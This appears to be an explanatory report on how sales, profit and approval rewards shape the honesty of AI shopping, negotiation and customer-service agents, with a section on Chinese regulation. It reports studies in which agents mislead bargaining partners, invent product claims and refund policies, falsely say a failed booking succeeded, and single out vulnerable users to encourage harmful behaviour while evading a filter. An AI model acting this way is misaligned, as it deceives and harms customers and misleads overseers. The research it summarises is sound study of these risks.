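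A model may not meet the standard its developer publishes. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), AI buyers and sellers bargained over groceries. In some trials, one side knew both sides' price limits and the other knew only its own. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 rated how honest the better-informed agent was about its own limit, from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness even at its own expense. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, where 1 means misleading but technically true. The two Claude models scored slightly lower than the rest, although Anthropic asks Claude in its constitution to be honest with the other side in a negotiation. People expect hagglers to hide their limits, so the result may not apply to an agent explaining a refund policy.

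### Training on profit and sales

In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, the models misled each other before any training on profit. In one trial, a Claude seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a bag of rice asked for $1.95 and called it a fair price. This didn't help the sellers much. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 sold to a buyer that hadn't been told its limit, it got 29% of the available gain and the buyer got 70%.

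The researchers then trained the agents by reinforcement learning, with profit as the reward. A seller's profit was the price minus the lowest price it would accept, and a buyer's was the highest price it would pay minus the price. Training made the agents better bargainers but less honest. Training both sides together didn't lead them to cooperate. Deals came to favour the seller, and the two sides' combined gain fell. Because the reward contained no penalty for deception, the experiment is a good test of a purely financial reward, but not of one that includes rules on honesty.

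El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a situation closer to online retail. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. For each product, the model wrote two pitches, and 20 simulated customers with different personalities chose between them. One training method taught the model to reproduce the pitch that most customers preferred, and a second also taught it to predict their comments. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check new pitches against the product descriptions.

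| Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Pitches that misrepresent the product |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | – | 0.91% |
| Qwen, trained on choices | 50.08% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, trained on choices and comments | 50.52% | 1.27% |
| Llama, untrained | – | 2.28% |
| Llama, trained on choices | 56.26% | 2.41% |
| Llama, trained on choices and comments | 55.93% | 2.60% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. Such claims became more common in all four trained versions, even though the models were prompted to stay truthful. El and Zou call this pattern Moloch's Bargain, in which models become more competitive but less aligned.

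The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of Llama. The deception rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The relative increase in deception was largest for Qwen, whose sales barely changed. The training made false claims somewhat more common, but the experiment doesn't show that those claims increased sales.

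The same methods had larger and less consistent effects on social-media posts. After training on choices and comments, the share of posts containing false information rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama. Both trained models also won more engagement. In a separate test, human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the pitches became more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the extra misstatements persuaded anyone.

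### Denying customers what they are owed

A service agent that wrongly denies a customer a refund may be lying, or it may have misunderstood the policy. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a benchmark that separates lying from ignorance. The researchers first show the model the policy and the customer's record and ask a neutral question, such as whether the customer is entitled to a refund to the original payment method. If the model later denies that entitlement, they count the denial as a lie only if the model answered the neutral question correctly.

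The model then talks to a simulated customer under one of three sets of instructions. The first gives it a business goal, such as keeping the money in the company, without mentioning lying. The second tells it to deny the claim and invent a reason. The third gives it no conflicting goal. A judge model must quote the false statement from the conversation, and a program checks that the tested model wrote it.

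The benchmark covers eight kinds of service, including retail refunds, airline refunds and debt collection. In 64 of its 112 cases, the customer is owed something, and in the other 48 the company is right to refuse. The researchers tested 18 models. Some rarely lied under business pressure alone, while others lied in several kinds of service. Most models lied much more when directly instructed to. In five of the eight services, models most often lied by inventing a policy, such as a rule against refunds for opened packages.

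The researchers also used the benchmark for training. Training for honesty clearly reduced lying. None of the rewards aligned with the company's interests increased lying by more than chance could explain, but with only 64 cases in which a customer was owed something, a small increase would have been hard to detect. Training graded on deception didn't make the models lie more often under business pressure, though their lies in conversations without such pressure succeeded more often.

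This weakens the claim that commercial rewards always corrupt a model. The outcome seems to depend on whether false statements increase the reward and whether anything penalises them. ByteDance's experiments with OlaMind also suggest this, since removing the penalty for false or unsupported statements made such statements much more common.

### Targeting people who are easy to please

Training an agent on user approval can teach it to deceive users, even though approval seems a safer goal than sales because it comes from the people the agent is meant to help. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one scenario, a user asks the assistant to book a flight, but the booking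 tool fails. The user can't see the failure and gives a worse rating if the assistant admits it, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through.

Williams and colleagues then had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk people out of them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This was harder to recognise as harmful, and the filter missed much of it.

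In another scenario, users discussed personal problems such as drug use. Most rated good advice highly, but 2% rewarded the assistant for encouraging the harmful behaviour. The assistant learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encouraged them, while giving everyone else good advice. Mixing in safety data, even as three-quarters of the training set, did little to reduce this, but it improved the models' scores on standard tests for flattery and toxicity, which could give a developer false confidence.

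All the users were simulated, and the researchers built in the weakness that the assistant exploited. The study shows that training can produce an assistant that finds such people if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many customers of a real shop would respond that way. The harmful behaviour also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to one small Llama model. No direct replication of this study or of *Moloch's Bargain* appears to have been published. The closest evidence from real users is Meta's experiment with heart reactions, in which the policy learned to say goodbye too often, a much less serious example of the same kind of shortcut as encouraging drug use.

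The result matters for companies that personalise their agents. Meituan's conduct judge rewards replies that suit the customer's temperament, and E-GenRM infers tastes from a shopper's history. An agent that can infer a customer's preference for quiet appliances may also be able to infer that the customer gives up easily.

### A sales agent trained with limits

Tannenbaum's study is the most direct test of whether a company can reward selling while limiting the harm. The company first trained Javo to imitate sellers in real conversations. It then used 190,000 preference pairs in which the preferred reply came before progress towards a sale and the rejected reply came before the customer stalled or left. It used another 34,000 examples to teach Javo not to invent discounts or product claims, and to disclose that it is an AI when asked.

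| Version | Sales benchmark, out of 10 | Retail service tasks completed under store policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, before training | 5.73 | 65% |
| Trained only to imitate sellers | 6.51 | 70% |
| Full training without the limits | 7.13 | 58% |
| Full training | 7.01 | 73% |

Without the limits, Javo sold slightly better than the untrained model but followed store policy less closely. Adding the limits raised the policy score by 15 points and lowered the sales score by only 0.12. In this experiment, the sales reward created a problem that the company could largely fix.

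The live trial ran on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The sites randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to no agent, Javo or an agent based on GPT-5.2, with human sales staff as a fourth option on 20 of the sites. Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10.0% compared with no agent. The return rate was 4.0% with Javo and 4.1% without an agent. Complaints per 1,000 visitors were 0.18 with Javo and 0.20 without an agent. Human auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's messages and 0.56% of the GPT-5.2 agent's messages.

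These are the best published figures on harm from a commercially trained sales agent, but they come from the founder of the company that sells it. Many of the sites came through Tannenbaum's own business contacts. The plan allowed Javo's conversion rate to be up to 10% below that of human staff, while the results use a limit of 7%, although Javo met both. It is also hard to explain why Javo reportedly earned 16.9% more per visitor than the GPT-5.2 agent, when the plan had expected 1% to 4%. Together with Javo's 10.0% gain over no agent, this implies that the GPT-5.2 agent reduced revenue by about 6%. A leading general model may really have driven customers away, but an independent team should check the data before anyone relies on the comparison.

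### Rules that already apply in China

Chinese companies must follow several sets of national rules that cover parts of the systems described here, although none regulates reward models by name.

The rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover systems that rank, recommend, generate content or dispatch work. Article 8 bans models designed to induce addiction or excessive spending. Article 21 bans unreasonable differences in price or other terms based on a consumer's preferences or buying habits. Article 17 requires providers to let people turn off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Article 22 requires an easy way to complain, with a stated procedure and time limit. These provisions are firmer on some of the five questions than any of the companies' papers.

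These rules don't prohibit rewards based on sales, and it is hard to say when such a reward would count as inducing excessive spending. Javo's extra revenue, for instance, could include both purchases people were glad to make and purchases they couldn't afford. It is also unclear whether Article 21 covers compensation. If an agent gave vouchers to angry customers and refused patient ones with the same claim, the customers' behaviour would have affected what they received, but a voucher for a late meal may not count as a term of the sale.

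The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They require companies to have consent or another lawful basis for using personal information in training. Article 8 requires clear labelling rules, quality checks and training for annotators. The article seems to cover preference labels, since they are part of developing a generative model. A company can meet these requirements without publishing anything about them.

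The Personal Information Protection Law also requires companies to assess the risks before using personal information for automated decisions or passing it to another organisation. They must keep the assessment for at least three years but need not publish it. The law entitles people to an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and lets them refuse one made by automation alone. Suspending an account could plausibly count as a significant effect, though refusing a five-yuan voucher probably wouldn't.

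If Meituan deployed the agent with its instruction to pose as a human and no label, the company would probably break China's rules on deep synthesis. Since January 2023, these rules have required a conspicuous label on dialogue services that imitate a person and could confuse the public. The team reports no live use of the agent, so this is a concern about its design rather than evidence of a violation.

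In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for human-like interactive services, meaning AI systems that imitate a personality and engage people emotionally. The draft would ban the use of algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or emotional traps to push users into unreasonable decisions. Its main target was companion chatbots, which have little in common with an agent that only processes refunds. A shopping assistant that befriends its users would resemble them much more.

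Delivery workers have their own protections. In July 2021, seven government bodies issued guidance that food-delivery platforms should not assess couriers against the strictest result of their algorithms and should allow reasonable delivery times. Under Article 20 of the 2022 rules, platforms that dispatch work must protect workers' pay and rest. These rules deal with how platforms assign and assess work, so they don't stop a rise in orders from increasing the pressure on couriers. They could become relevant to a customer-service agent if the platform used the agent's findings about late meals to penalise couriers.

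### Voluntary safety commitments

Voluntary AI safety commitments deal mostly with other dangers. None of the eight companies introduced at the start was among the first 16 to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Those signatories, which included Amazon, the Chinese developer Zhipu AI and Kakao's South Korean rival Naver, promised to set thresholds for severe risks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. Kakao joined a broader pledge by businesses at the same summit. In December 2024, Alibaba and 16 other Chinese companies signed commitments organised by China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. These commitments include testing models for weaknesses and being open about the models' limits.

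The commitments in both documents don't cover refunds or product advice, so a company's signature is little evidence of how its shop assistant treats customers. The commitments matter more for the large general models that some of these companies also build. Meituan's LongCat-2.5 competes with leading models on several benchmarks, and anyone can download it, so it raises a question of severe risks that a voucher agent doesn't.

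### Three views of the risk

One view is that a narrow reward poses little danger if the company tests the agent on real customers. An agent that can only recommend products or issue one voucher has few ways to do serious harm, and the company can switch it off when complaints rise. The best evidence for this view is Javo's live trial, where revenue rose without an increase in returns or complaints. KnownLieBench's finding that business-aligned rewards didn't measurably increase lying also supports it.

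The main objection is that averages can hide harm to a minority, such as the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. Javo's trial allowed complaints to rise by up to 0.05 per 1,000 visitors. If all the harm fell on 2% of visitors, their complaint rate could rise from 0.20 to 2.70 per 1,000 before the average reached that limit. The trial also allowed the return rate to rise by half a percentage point, so the rate for 2% of orders could rise by 25 points without crossing the limit. The results show no sign of this, but the trial's main safety checks weren't designed to find it. A company could look for such harm by comparing results for customers who are elderly, new to the service or unusually quick to accept a refusal.

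Others see a conflict of interest in the reward itself. A company chooses what to reward, profits from the result and usually decides what counts as success. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' bargaining agents became less honest when trained on profit, and Javo followed store policy less well until the company added limits. The conflict can also affect the rules meant to ensure good conduct. ByteDance's penalty for admitting liability makes no exception for cases where the platform is at fault. Meituan says it wants its future assistants to take the user's side, but it also presents negotiating ability as a strength of its after-sales system.

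Shop assistants on commission have the same conflict, and people still find them useful. Javo made fewer unsupported claims than GPT-5.2, a general model that hadn't been trained to sell for this company. So the conflict is a reason to examine the reward closely, but it doesn't prove that customers are worse off. The comparison with human staff is limited, though, because a salesperson can report a bad instruction or refuse to mislead a customer, and their habits affect only the people they serve. One reward can shape millions of conversations at once, and those customers have no way to compare what they were told.

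According to the third view, consumer, labour and platform law already provides enough protection, so these companies don't need alignment norms as well. Chinese consumers can return most goods bought online within seven days without giving a reason, and can claim three times the price, with a minimum of 500 yuan, if a seller defrauded them. In October 2021, the State Administration for Market Regulation fined Meituan 3.44 billion yuan for pushing restaurants into exclusive deals. A company that faces such penalties has a strong reason to control its agents, regardless of what its researchers write in an impact statement.

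Yet legal protection often depends on someone noticing the breach. Every case in KnownLieBench rests on a written rule from a legal source or an official retailer policy, and some models still denied customers what they were entitled to under those rules. A customer who believes an invented policy has no reason to complain. Regulators could detect such breaches from company records, but the 2022 rules themselves cap the fine for using models that induce excessive spending at 100,000 yuan, which is trivial for a large platform. The law also sets only a minimum: it can require Meituan to honour a valid claim, but it doesn't require an agent to tell customers that they could have asked for more.
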